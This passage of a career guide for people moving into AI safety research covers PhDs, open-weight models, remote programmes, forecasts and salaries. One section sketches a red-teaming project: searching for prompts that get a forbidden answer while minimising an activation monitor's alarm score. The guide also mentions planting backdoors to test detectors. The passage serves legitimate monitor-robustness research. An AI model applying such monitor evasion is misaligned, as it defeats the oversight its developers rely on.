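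The alternatives teach less of this. Research engineers and assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas. Independent researchers choose their own but have nobody to correct them, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. He also notes that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates. This is weak evidence that the training helps, since doctoral programmes select people who were already promising.

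The main drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes. Gleave considers five years of preparation unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, and much more attractive to someone who expects it to take ten. A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* replied that a doctorate could still be worthwhile if it made a person's research three times as good for half the time, which would give 3 × ½ = 1.5 times the value. More generally, if somebody has *T* years in which research will be useful and spends *d* of them on a doctorate that produces nothing useful, the doctorate is worthwhile if *q*(*T* − *d*) is greater than *T*, where *q* is how many times more valuable their research becomes. Nobody has measured *q*, but with ten years available and a five-year doctorate, it must be above 2. With six years available, it must be above 6. A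 doctorate of three and a half years lowers the ten-year threshold to about 1.5, and every useful paper written along the way lowers it further.

80,000 Hours considers how well a person suits a particular place more important than when powerful AI arrives, since students can do useful work and can leave if the outlook changes. This reasoning is sensible for an offer to work on a safety topic, but less convincing for one in an unrelated field, where the work done before leaving may be of little use.

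Another objection, from a critic of Gleave's post, is that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a doctorate under an adviser who lacks integrity. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisers, but he had seen many people become good researchers under flawed ones. He said doctorates drill in simple habits he often finds missing elsewhere, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He admitted that selection might explain part of these researchers' success. Both agreed that supervisors vary enormously, and Gleave added that many students have poor mental health.

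For someone who cannot move, the decision depends on the options nearby. Gleave bases his case on leading departments, and he says that an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. His advice applies almost unchanged to someone in Zurich, but someone whose only local department has no active researchers would probably learn more in a good company team, with a remote mentor for research.

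### Choosing projects that carry over

After joining a group, a student can often move toward safety most easily by changing the system they study. A student working on uncertainty estimation can apply the same method to a language model's answers instead of medical scans, and the supervisor still gets a paper in their usual field. The student can check a project's relevance by writing two sentences on who in alignment would use the result and for what. If nobody would, the project may still be worth doing for the training, but a second one like it needs a better reason.

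Gleave warns that a doctorate trains people to predict whether an experiment will work but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result matters for safety. He suggests keeping a list of ideas from the start and turning the best into proposals of a page or two. He recommends showing these to safety researchers, who can say whether the result would matter, and to other AI researchers, who can say whether the project is feasible and technically interesting.

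Some adjacent projects are really capabilities research. 80,000 Hours advises people to think carefully about this risk and notes that experts disagree about it. A student's small efficiency gain will probably have little effect, but after several years of such work, the student will have a publication record in capabilities rather than safety.

### Research without a company's internal systems

Outsiders can study a lot through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can retrain or attack such a model, read and alter its internal activity, or plant a backdoor and test whether a detector finds it. With closed models, they can only run experiments on behaviour, through paid access. They generally cannot examine a company's unreleased models, its training process, its records of real use or the internals of its closed models.

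Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 150 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

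How far open models lag depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a visual test with half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests may overstate it when an outside host runs a model badly. Even with an eight-month lag, researchers would have models that were among the best in the world less than a year ago. Such models are good enough for most questions about how models work or fail, but not for spotting a dangerous ability when it first appears.

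Computing costs are manageable for small models. As an example, a student might follow up *School of Reward Hacks* by testing whether a small model trained on harmless cheating starts to misbehave elsewhere, and whether adding ordinary examples prevents it:

- **Hardware:** a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. One graphics card with 48 GB leaves room to train a small set of added parameters.
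- **Training:** four mixtures of data with five random seeds each make 20 runs. At half an hour per run, they take 10 hours.
- **Testing:** 21 models, including the original, answer 2,000 prompts each. At half an hour per model, this takes about 10 hours.
- **Mistakes:** first attempts fail, so a realistic budget is four times the total, or about 80 hours.

Renting a GPU for 80 hours at $1–2 an hour would cost $80–160, and using a commercial model to grade the answers might add $50. These prices are assumptions, and actual prices change quickly. For a single project, buying a suitable GPU would cost far more than renting one.

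A clean negative result from this experiment would provide little evidence about larger models. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 GB at the same precision, so repeating the experiment on it would in practice require eight 80 GB cards. At $2–3 per card per hour, that is $16–24 an hour, and 80 hours would cost roughly $1,300–1,900 even if nothing ran more slowly.

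The smaller sum is trivial for a laboratory in Munich, but it can be significant for a beginner. WhiteBox Research, a nonprofit in Manila, paid people about $178 for completing its five-month part-time training programme, and the small experiment could cost that much or more.

### What happened in four countries

This route is easiest in a place like Zurich, but few places have a technical university as strong as ETH Zurich. *AgentDojo* came mostly from researchers there who worked on machine learning security. They could study a problem that directly interests safety researchers without leaving their field or city.

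Yong, a Malaysian, got into safety research through his knowledge of neglected languages. But he studied at Brown University in the United States, so his career doesn't show whether he could have done the same in Malaysia.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a fellowship for junior researchers in Cape Town. One fellow, Akash Kundu, worked on similarity-based cooperation, and another, Omer Abead, built a framework for testing whether AI agents know when to share private information. The head of AI Safety South Africa called the outcomes phenomenal, but this was an organiser's praise at a closing event, not independent evidence. The fellows' research posters don't show whether the fellowship leads to jobs, but the projects show that work on game theory and evaluation needs little equipment.

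The Philippine case is the most useful because it includes a prediction and what followed. Around 2020, Tan wrote a career guide that described AI safety as a pressing problem but did not recommend technical research to Filipinos. He believed they would need a doctorate from a top university abroad, and he had never heard of a Filipino with a foreign doctorate in computer science. He then found three on LinkedIn who had completed or were pursuing one, and concluded that a select few could enter the field. He had little evidence for either judgement, since he had not yet interviewed any experts.

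Carey thought people could contribute from outside the main countries but would generally want collaborators or a professorship. He advised those seeking a professorship to get a degree from one of the world's top 30 universities and then return home. He thought staying in the Philippines throughout was possible but hard, and would take either remote software work for a start-up or a long-term university job. He advised undergraduates to aim for papers and strong references, as he would anywhere.

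In 2023, Tan co-founded WhiteBox with two people who also had no doctorate. WhiteBox Research's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* describes one as a former machine learning engineer who had attended MATS workshops online and the other as a fourth-year computer science student. Kyle Reynoso joined as a teaching assistant while working as a machine learning engineer for an Australian start-up, a job close to the remote software work that Carey had in mind. He later worked on interpretability as a research fellow at Pivotal Research.

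WhiteBox's first programme, in 2024, accepted 13 of 53 applicants, and 10 of those 13 went on to guided research. Participants put in 10–15 hours a week, so they could keep studying or working. One team of four won third place and $300 in a research competition with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. In another competition, a team made up of Reynoso, one participant and a third person won first place and $1,000. These results are encouraging for people with an average age of 21, but weekend competitions are weak evidence of who will still be doing research in five years.

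The organisation was fragile. The student co-founder left because of health problems, and one funder rejected an application. Two weeks before the first group finished, Tan reported that WhiteBox still had no money for a second, although it did eventually run one. Local options have grown since then. Safe AI Philippines' *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub* describes training programmes for people changing careers, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reports on the first group from another programme, AI Safety Diliman. Both concentrate on policy. Carey had doubted that policy was important in a country with so little AI research.

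Tan's original guide was therefore too pessimistic about starting out. Filipinos without a foreign doctorate have learned interpretability, won small prizes and, in Reynoso's case, received a research fellowship. Carey's caution about a long-term career still looks sound, because none of these is a lasting, paid research job in the Philippines.

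## Shifting from adjacent work to alignment

Skills learned in an adjacent group help AI safety only if the person who learns them later works on it. A researcher can make that shift by redirecting part of a thesis, running a side project with an outside mentor, persuading the group to take up a safety problem, or changing employer. The main danger is that people prepare for years and never make the shift, and long preparation is riskier in light of forecasts published in 2026.

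### Four ways to shift

Redirecting a thesis chapter is usually the least disruptive way to move into alignment, because the student keeps the stipend, the supervisor and most of the code. The student needs a supervisor who accepts the new subject and can still judge the work, and enough time left for one failed experiment. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* counts being stuck with a doubtful topic as a reason against taking a PhD place, since students quite often want to switch. If the supervisor sets the first project, the second or third is the natural time to shift.

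A side project suits people whose supervisor or employer has no interest in safety. It needs an outside mentor, whom a remote programme can provide, and often the employer's written permission to publish. It also needs a small research question, because eight hours a week for six months comes to about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. That is enough time to reproduce a published result and add one new experiment.

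Persuading the whole group to work on safety is harder, but it gives the researcher colleagues to discuss it with, which people outside the hubs most often lack. A professor will want to know whether safety work leads to papers and grants. The researcher can make the case by presenting a safety paper that uses the group's methods, running a two-week pilot experiment, and then offering to supervise a master's student on the problem. A postdoc or senior engineer can do this more easily than a first-year student.

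To change employers, people need a track record that strangers can check. Those who cannot move also need an employer that hires locally or remotely. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people enter AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but others take far longer. Experienced professionals often take an introductory course, apply for very selective posts, and get rejected early without feedback. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals making substantial efforts to join the field, including people with decades of experience close to hiring and management.

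Even with a job offer, switching to AI safety may not be worthwhile. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* recommends asking who else would do the job. If the runner-up would have done it almost as well, the new employee adds only the small difference between them, and may have given up a good salary to do so. This matters most to mid-career people, who have more to lose.

### From image classifiers to a safety paper

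Suppose a doctoral student in adversarial robustness has a method for altering images so that a classifier mislabels them and a second network, built to detect tampering, fails to detect the change. A similar problem exists in AI safety. A company can monitor a language model with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to help with something dangerous. The student asks whether an attacker can get a forbidden answer without setting off the alarm.

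The attack searches for a prompt *x* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*) + *λm*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model complies, *m*(*x*) is the monitor's alarm score, and *λ* is the weight the search gives to avoiding the alarm. With *λ* = 0, the alarm score has no effect on the attack, which gives a baseline. Most of the new engineering comes from the switch to text. A program can change a pixel very slightly, but it can only replace a word with another word, so it has to try many replacements.

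| Month | Step | When to stop or change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read recent work on monitors and send a two-page proposal to the supervisor and two safety researchers | Somebody has already done it, or nobody would use the result |
| 2 | Build a monitor for an open-weight model and measure how many dangerous requests it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate | The monitor fails even without an attack |
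| 3–4 | Adapt the search to text and try it on 20 requests with *λ* = 0 | The attack cannot break the unmonitored model |
| 5–6 | Run 100 requests against three monitors on each of two models, with three random seeds | The runs take far longer than planned |
| 7 | Retrain the monitors on the successful attacks, then attack them again | The attacks so far have hardly ever escaped the monitors |
| 8–9 | Write the paper, get outside comments and submit it | The main claim does not survive the comments |

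The full comparison needs 100 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,800 attacks. At ten minutes each, they take 300 hours, which would cost $300–600 at the $1–2 hourly rental price assumed earlier.

Suppose the monitors catch 95% of the attacks that ignore them and 40% of those designed to avoid them. The supervisor gets a paper showing that the group's method works in a harder setting. A safety team learns not to rely on such a monitor alone, and learns from the work in month 7 whether retraining solves the problem. Without that work, the paper would mostly present one more attack. The student should warn the models' developers before publication and keep the working prompts private.

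Nine months is optimistic for anyone who also teaches, and peer review will add several more. But by the end the student has a thesis chapter, and a safety researcher may know the work well enough to comment on the next proposal.

### People who never shift

Building skills in an adjacent field has no natural end, because there is always another paper to finish or a promotion within reach. Meanwhile, a person's reputation, friends and funding become tied to that field. Nobody seems to have counted how many people set out to prepare for alignment research and never started it.

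*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018) presents a related worry from AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. He feared that people who care about safety but take jobs in capabilities research would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill up with worried people who all assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem. He made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build skills for safety work later. The adjacent route depends on this exception, and people can fail to notice when they are no longer junior enough for it to apply.

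One commenter replied that some capabilities research may help with safety. Researchers could list the properties they want in future AI systems, such as resistance to adversarial examples, interpretability and well-calibrated confidence, and then favour designs that have them. They could also develop commercial uses that share features with the safety problem. The commenter gave self-driving cars as an example but acknowledged a weakness in it, since a car has to decide in real time, while a very powerful AI system should probably take its time and ask people what they want.

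This reply is reasonable, but it makes self-deception harder to detect. A robustness researcher who says "my work already helps" may well be right, so the claim needs an outside check.

A dated review guards against drift. The researcher writes down a date and some criteria on joining the group, while there is still little to defend. Somebody who starts in January 2027 might choose January 2028 and these criteria:

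- I have made at least one piece of work on a safety problem public, however short.
- A full-time safety researcher outside my group has read it and told me what they would use it for.
- I spent at least a third of my research hours in the past six months on safety.
- I have applied for at least three safety posts, grants or programmes.

The researcher should also write on the page what they will do if two or more of the answers are no, for example change topic, supervisor or employer within three months. A friend outside the group should keep a copy and ask for evidence, since colleagues have their own reasons to want the researcher to stay. Illness or a new child may justify one postponement, to another fixed date. The researcher may also conclude that the adjacent field suits them better, which is a respectable outcome if they stop describing it as preparation for alignment work.

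### The capabilities objection

Critch said speeding up AI was not his main worry, but other people do object to adjacent work for that reason. A reinforcement learning group may publish a method that makes every company's training cheaper. Even robustness work can speed up AI, because customers will pay for a model that fails less often.

The usual reply is that one junior researcher changes very little. The four companies in the Glass.ai count have more than 11,000 employees. If AI progress depended only on that headcount, one more person working for four years would advance it by 4/11,000 of a year, or about three hours. Four years among the roughly 600 people in technical safety would advance that field by 4/600 of a year, or 58 hours. These estimates are crude, because many of the 11,000 do no research and a great deal of AI research happens elsewhere. But they show why a modest amount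 of early capabilities work could be worth it for someone who does move to alignment later.

This reply has limits. Rogers-Smith describes impact as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of it, so average impact is a poor guide to the impact of the rare student whose method everybody adopts. The reply is also a weaker defence for a career adviser, who may send hundreds of people into such groups. And anyone who says their capabilities work is too small to matter should expect their early safety work to be small too.

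*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* extends the objection to safety teams inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. In an online discussion about choosing jobs, one participant instead recommended working on applications of existing AI and avoiding anything that advances the frontier, including infrastructure for a company that does so. A beginner with several offers can easily follow this advice by choosing a group that tests or explains models over one that makes them more efficient. Someone with only one offer has a harder choice, and should at least find out whether the group will let them change topic after the first paper.

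### When very capable AI may arrive

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The update defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason he moved the date was that the length of software tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling every four months, not every five and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

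The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the institute defined AGI much more demandingly. A commercial system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Their chance of AGI is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and roughly 20% by 2039.

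The two medians are 22 years apart partly because the milestones differ. A company could automate its programming long before AI can do a lawyer's job. But the forecasters also disagree. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It also said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

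Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, the speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues used. In their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions.

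Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than the forecasts imply. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so this does not directly contradict METR.

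The institute's experts may be too cautious. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the METR report. Their median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that AI experts underestimated it and superforecasters underestimated it even more. This is a reason not to plan around 2050 alone, though it does not prove that AGI, as the institute defines it, will arrive before then.

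### How long to prepare

Long preparation, such as a doctorate, makes less sense the sooner very capable AI arrives. Choosing is harder when an early and a late date both seem possible. In the following example, which uses invented values, each year of alignment research is worth 1 if the person starts now, 1.5 after one year of preparation, and 2 after four years. Only work done before very capable AI arrives counts.

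| | Start now | Prepare for 1 year | Prepare for 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 2 years | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AI arrives in 15 years | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 8.5 | 11.25 | 11 |

Even with a 50% chance that AI arrives in only two years, some preparation is better than none, because it loses little if AI comes early and gains a lot if it comes late. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that uncertainty about when AI will arrive lowers the expected loss from delay. But a year of research may be worth more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. If it is worth 3.5 times as much, preparing for four years is no better than starting now. Preparing for one year is still better than starting now unless that research is worth at least 12 times as much.

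The example supports choosing short preparation that produces something useful along the way. Someone entering a doctorate in 2026 or 2027 would do well to start safety work in the first year, as a side project if necessary. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it relies on having time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later. For someone supporting a family, this is a reason not to spend all their savings on one year of full-time study.

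### Skills that may lose value

*The career and the community* (2019) argued that people who want to do good put too much weight on skills and too little on contacts, credentials and money. It also assumed that people generally make their biggest difference later in their careers, which is less safe to assume now. Its point about skills has held up better, since AI is taking over some of the technical work that beginners spend years learning.

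According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's staff still ran the research and used AI largely as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but progress was only 1.9 times as fast. Employees may be exaggerating, or AI may be speeding up tasks that were not holding the research back. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, took METR's conclusions to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

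Writing routine experiment code is probably the skill most exposed to automation by AI. Reproducing a published paper still teaches a beginner how experiments work, but it will impress employers less if an AI agent could have done most of it. Beginners should therefore be able to explain which results they distrusted and how they checked them. An engineer who planned to spend three years becoming a faster programmer first should probably move to alignment sooner.

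Research taste, the ability to choose good questions and notice misleading results, should keep its value for longer, though AI may soon match it. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods, which extrapolates the research taste of AI systems, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. The value of references and working relationships depends less on what AI can do, and savings let a person change direction quickly.

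Automation may also help people outside the hubs. A lone researcher in Manila can now get programming help that once required a colleague. But Anthropic's speed-up came from unreleased models, so its own researchers benefit first. The researcher in Manila would do better to choose a question that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to be working on, such as how well a model's safety training works in Tagalog.

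## Remote programmes, jobs and grants

A person can go from a first course to a supervised research project without leaving home, and most of the steps are free. The usual order is an introductory course, practice in running experiments on language models, a mentored project, and then a paid fellowship, job or grant. The early stages are open to people in almost any country. Most people who apply for mentored projects are rejected, and paid research from home is even harder to find.

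### First courses and technical practice

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with offices in London and San Francisco, runs one of the most common entry courses. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, the course is free and takes 30 hours, either over six days or at five hours a week for six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then meet in groups of about eight for a two-hour video call with someone who knows the field. Applicants should already understand roughly how a language model learns, and BlueDot has a two-hour course for those who don't. It runs groups in many time zones and assigns people to them by availability.

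Graduates leave with an overview of the field and some contacts, but nothing that would convince a stranger that they can do research. BlueDot Impact therefore offers a follow-up, the Project Sprint, in which participants spend another 30 hours on a small technical project with weekly mentoring. They can apply for funding for computing. Thirty hours is enough to reproduce part of a paper, but rarely to find anything new.

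Research engineering takes longer to learn. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches it to about 30 people at a time in London, but its materials are public and it has an online group for people studying alone. Students build and train a small language model, study interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation, and finish with a one-week project. At 40 hours a week, the four core weeks take about 160 hours, so someone studying ten hours a week needs about four months. A doctoral student who already runs experiments in a related research group can skip much of this.

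Many people probably give up at this stage, since nobody notices when a lone student stops. BASE (Black in AI Safety and Ethics) teaches ARENA's curriculum online to up to 20 people, at weekends over 12 weeks. Its funding application, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, lists dropout among the main risks, because participants may struggle with the pace, the coding or even setting up their computers. Its remedies are smaller units, regular office hours, teaching assistants and live Sunday sessions where participants do the exercises together. Someone outside the course could copy the live sessions with one reliable study partner. The application budgets $11,000 for computing for 40 participants, or $275 each, which is a rough guide to what the exercises cost. TARA teaches parts of the same curriculum free and in person on Saturdays in several Asia-Pacific cities.

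### Mentored projects

The largest remote research programme is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which the nonprofit Kairos runs twice a year. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. Mentees work for three months on a question their mentor has proposed. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, they choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, many have never done research before, and most projects lead to a paper or preprint.

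A participant who chooses to work five hours a week puts in 65 hours over 13 weeks, which is enough for a modest part of somebody else's paper. Choosing 20 hours a week brings the total to 260, which may be enough to lead part of the work and earn a detailed reference. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, which they may have to divide among several people.

SPAR mentors choose their own mentees. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Extra applications seem to help, but each adds less. If the outcomes were independent, someone with a 33% chance overall from eight applications would have about a 5% chance with each (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), compared with 7% to 13% for someone who sent one or two, perhaps because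 people apply first to the projects that suit them best. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so a less famous mentor who needs the applicant's exact skills is often the better choice.

Competition has since become much tougher. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a later round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each person applied once, roughly one in eleven or twelve gets a place. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, so a well-prepared applicant's chances have probably fallen less than the average applicant's.

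AI Safety Camp is smaller. Its 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026 and offered 27 projects. Participants had to work ten hours a week and join a weekly meeting. The projects vary more than SPAR's. Some involve campaigning to slow down AI, and one involves starting a YouTube channel. These may be worth doing, but they are less useful to somebody who needs a research record. AI Safety Camp says the next edition's budget includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

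BASE also runs a fellowship, which lasted 13 weeks from September to December 2026. According to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026), applicants to the technical track take a coding test before they apply to individual mentors. BASE received more than 400 expressions of interest within about two months of its launch, and its first cohort had 20 fellows. The acceptance rate was probably above 5%, because expressing interest takes less effort than applying.

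| Programme | Time | Pay | Acceptance rate | Meeting times | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | None | Not published with the course terms | Groups in many time zones | No country limit listed |
| ARENA's public materials | About 160 hours | None | Open to all | None | Anyone |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for 3 months | None; some prizes | 13–33% in autumn 2025, probably lower now | Set with the mentor | People in any country |
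| AI Safety Camp | 10 hours a week for 3 months | Some stipends for people on low incomes | Not published with the project list | Weekly team meeting | No country limit listed |
| BASE fellowship | Part-time for 13 weeks | None listed | Not published with the call | Hours agreed individually | Black applicants worldwide |

Effective Altruism's 2025 listing, *Mentor*, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs, according to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, but this funding does not cover living costs.

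Remote programmes can still involve inconvenient hours. At SPAR's Demo Day in December 2025, where participants presented their work to employers, the participants' career fair started at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 8:30 p.m. in Lagos and 3:30 a.m. on Sunday in Manila. Before accepting a place, an applicant in Asia should ask when the mentor holds calls.

### Placement figures and what they leave open

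Organisations that train people need to show funders that their graduates find work, and they count this in different ways.

| Organisation | Reported outcome | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time posts at core AI safety organisations | Everyone in its programmes from mid-2024 to 2026, more than 1,000 people |
| BlueDot, earlier figure | 25% report an impactful role within six months | Graduates, at a time when BlueDot had over 6,000 alumni |
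| BlueDot, late 2026 | "100s" working on making AI go well | More than 10,000 people trained since 2022 |
| AI Safety Camp | 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organisations | Alumni of all editions up to early 2026 |

Kairos had an AI agent search for former participants and then checked each case by hand. It considers 80 a conservative count. That is less than 8% of the more than 1,000 participants, but many of them are students who have not yet looked for a job. The figure also covers student organisers and workshop guests, so it is not a placement rate for SPAR.

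BlueDot's two figures are hard to reconcile. The 25%, which comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's website, would be 1,500 people out of 6,000, whereas "100s" out of more than 10,000 is under 10%. Most likely, either the 25% covers only graduates who answered a survey, or an "impactful role" can be outside AI safety. The AI Safety Camp numbers can't be converted to a rate because their source, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, doesn't give the number of participants.

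Even a perfect count of placements would not show what a programme caused, because of selection effects and because participants apply for jobs and other programmes at the same time. One former SPAR mentee was offered an AI safety role at Google while still on the programme and credits SPAR with helping. She may be right, but the count would include her even if she would have got the offer without SPAR. Surveys add further bias. According to an analysis of 123 replies to a survey by MATS, which runs an in-person fellowship, successful alumni were more likely to answer, and their answers about how MATS affected them are only their opinions.

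A better test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If 24 of 200 narrowly accepted applicants worked in AI safety two years later, compared with 18 of 200 narrowly rejected ones, that would suggest the programme was responsible for about six of the 24 careers. SPAR could run this comparison because it has thousands of applicants and acknowledges that the difference between those it accepts and rejects can be small. Kairos surveys participants before and after its programmes, and believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their careers mostly to its work. But these surveys cannot show what the participants would have done without a place.

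The low rates are a reason to choose a programme for what participants will gain even if it doesn't lead to a job. A public paper and a mentor who will act as a reference help with almost any later application, much more than a course certificate does.

### The skills employers ask for

The 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026 show which skills AI safety employers look for, but not which ones remote employers want. The board's staff tag each posting with its main skills, often more than one. Research appears on 43% of the postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on 19% each.

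Nearly half of the software engineering postings, 362 of 758, also list research, and another 414 postings combine research with policy. An engineer who can design an experiment and write it up therefore qualifies for many more posts than one who can only build what others specify. Information security is the most common skill in postings at the large AI companies, appearing in 49% of them, followed by software engineering at 39%. Computer security is therefore a good adjacent field for finding work, and it also overlaps with alignment. Research is a main skill in only 9% of the 349 leadership posts, where management matters far more.

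Jobs with a common tag can still be hard to get. The data contain no applicant numbers, and research posts probably attract the most candidates because so many training programmes prepare people for them. Some organisations also fill posts without advertising them, and some advertise the same post twice.

### Remote, and remote within the United States

Kairos describes itself as remote-first. In 2026, it advertised generalist posts at $105,000–145,000, rising to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with extra pay in other hubs such as London. Its working conditions still favour people in the Americas and western Europe. For its *SPAR Research Manager* post, Kairos preferred people who could attend meetings during the US East Coast working day, and its staff were spread from the US West Coast to central Europe. When it is 9 a.m. in New York, it is 4 or 5 p.m. in Nairobi and 9 or 10 p.m.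 in Manila. The post also required three to six trips a year, mostly to the United States, so a remote employee might still need a visa.

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, a vacancy from August 2026, has a separate salary range for each location:

| Location | Salary |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $151,000–176,000 |
| Washington | $133,000–155,000 |
| Remote within the United States | $116,000–135,000 |
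| London | £93,000–109,000 |
| Remote elsewhere | £81,000–94,000 |

Remote staff outside the United States earn about 13% less than staff in London, and those in the United States earn about 23% less than staff in San Francisco. Someone in a cheap city would probably save more than that in rent, and £81,000 is far above a normal research salary in most low- and middle-income countries. However, 80,000 Hours preferred to hold its final multi-day assessment in person, and payment for it depended on candidates' right to work where they took it.

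Some posts allow remote work only from certain countries. The Anthropic Fellows programme paid $3,850 a week in 2026, but according to Signpost News' *Applications Open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, only eligible people in the United States, the UK or Canada could take part remotely. Organisations that train people online do not necessarily hire remotely. On Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* in mid-2026, BlueDot's posts were in San Francisco and London, while Kairos and 80,000 Hours also accepted remote staff.

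Most of these remote jobs are in research support, which means supervising programmes, advising applicants or finding candidates for employers. They can provide a salary and excellent contacts, but for someone who wants to do alignment research, it is worth checking how many hours a week the job leaves for it. It is also worth asking early which countries the organisation can legally employ people in, since an advertisement that says "remote" may not specify this.

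### Contractors and local intermediaries

A foreign organisation usually has to register as an employer in a researcher's country before it can put them on its payroll there. Few small nonprofits will do this for one person, so most either take the researcher on as a contractor or hire through an intermediary, often called an employer of record.

Contractors send invoices, pay their own tax and social contributions, and normally get no paid holiday, sick pay or notice period unless the contract grants them. Kairos' *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* is one such role in AI safety. Part-time contracts can suit doctoral students or people trying out the field alongside another job, if their visa or employer allows it.

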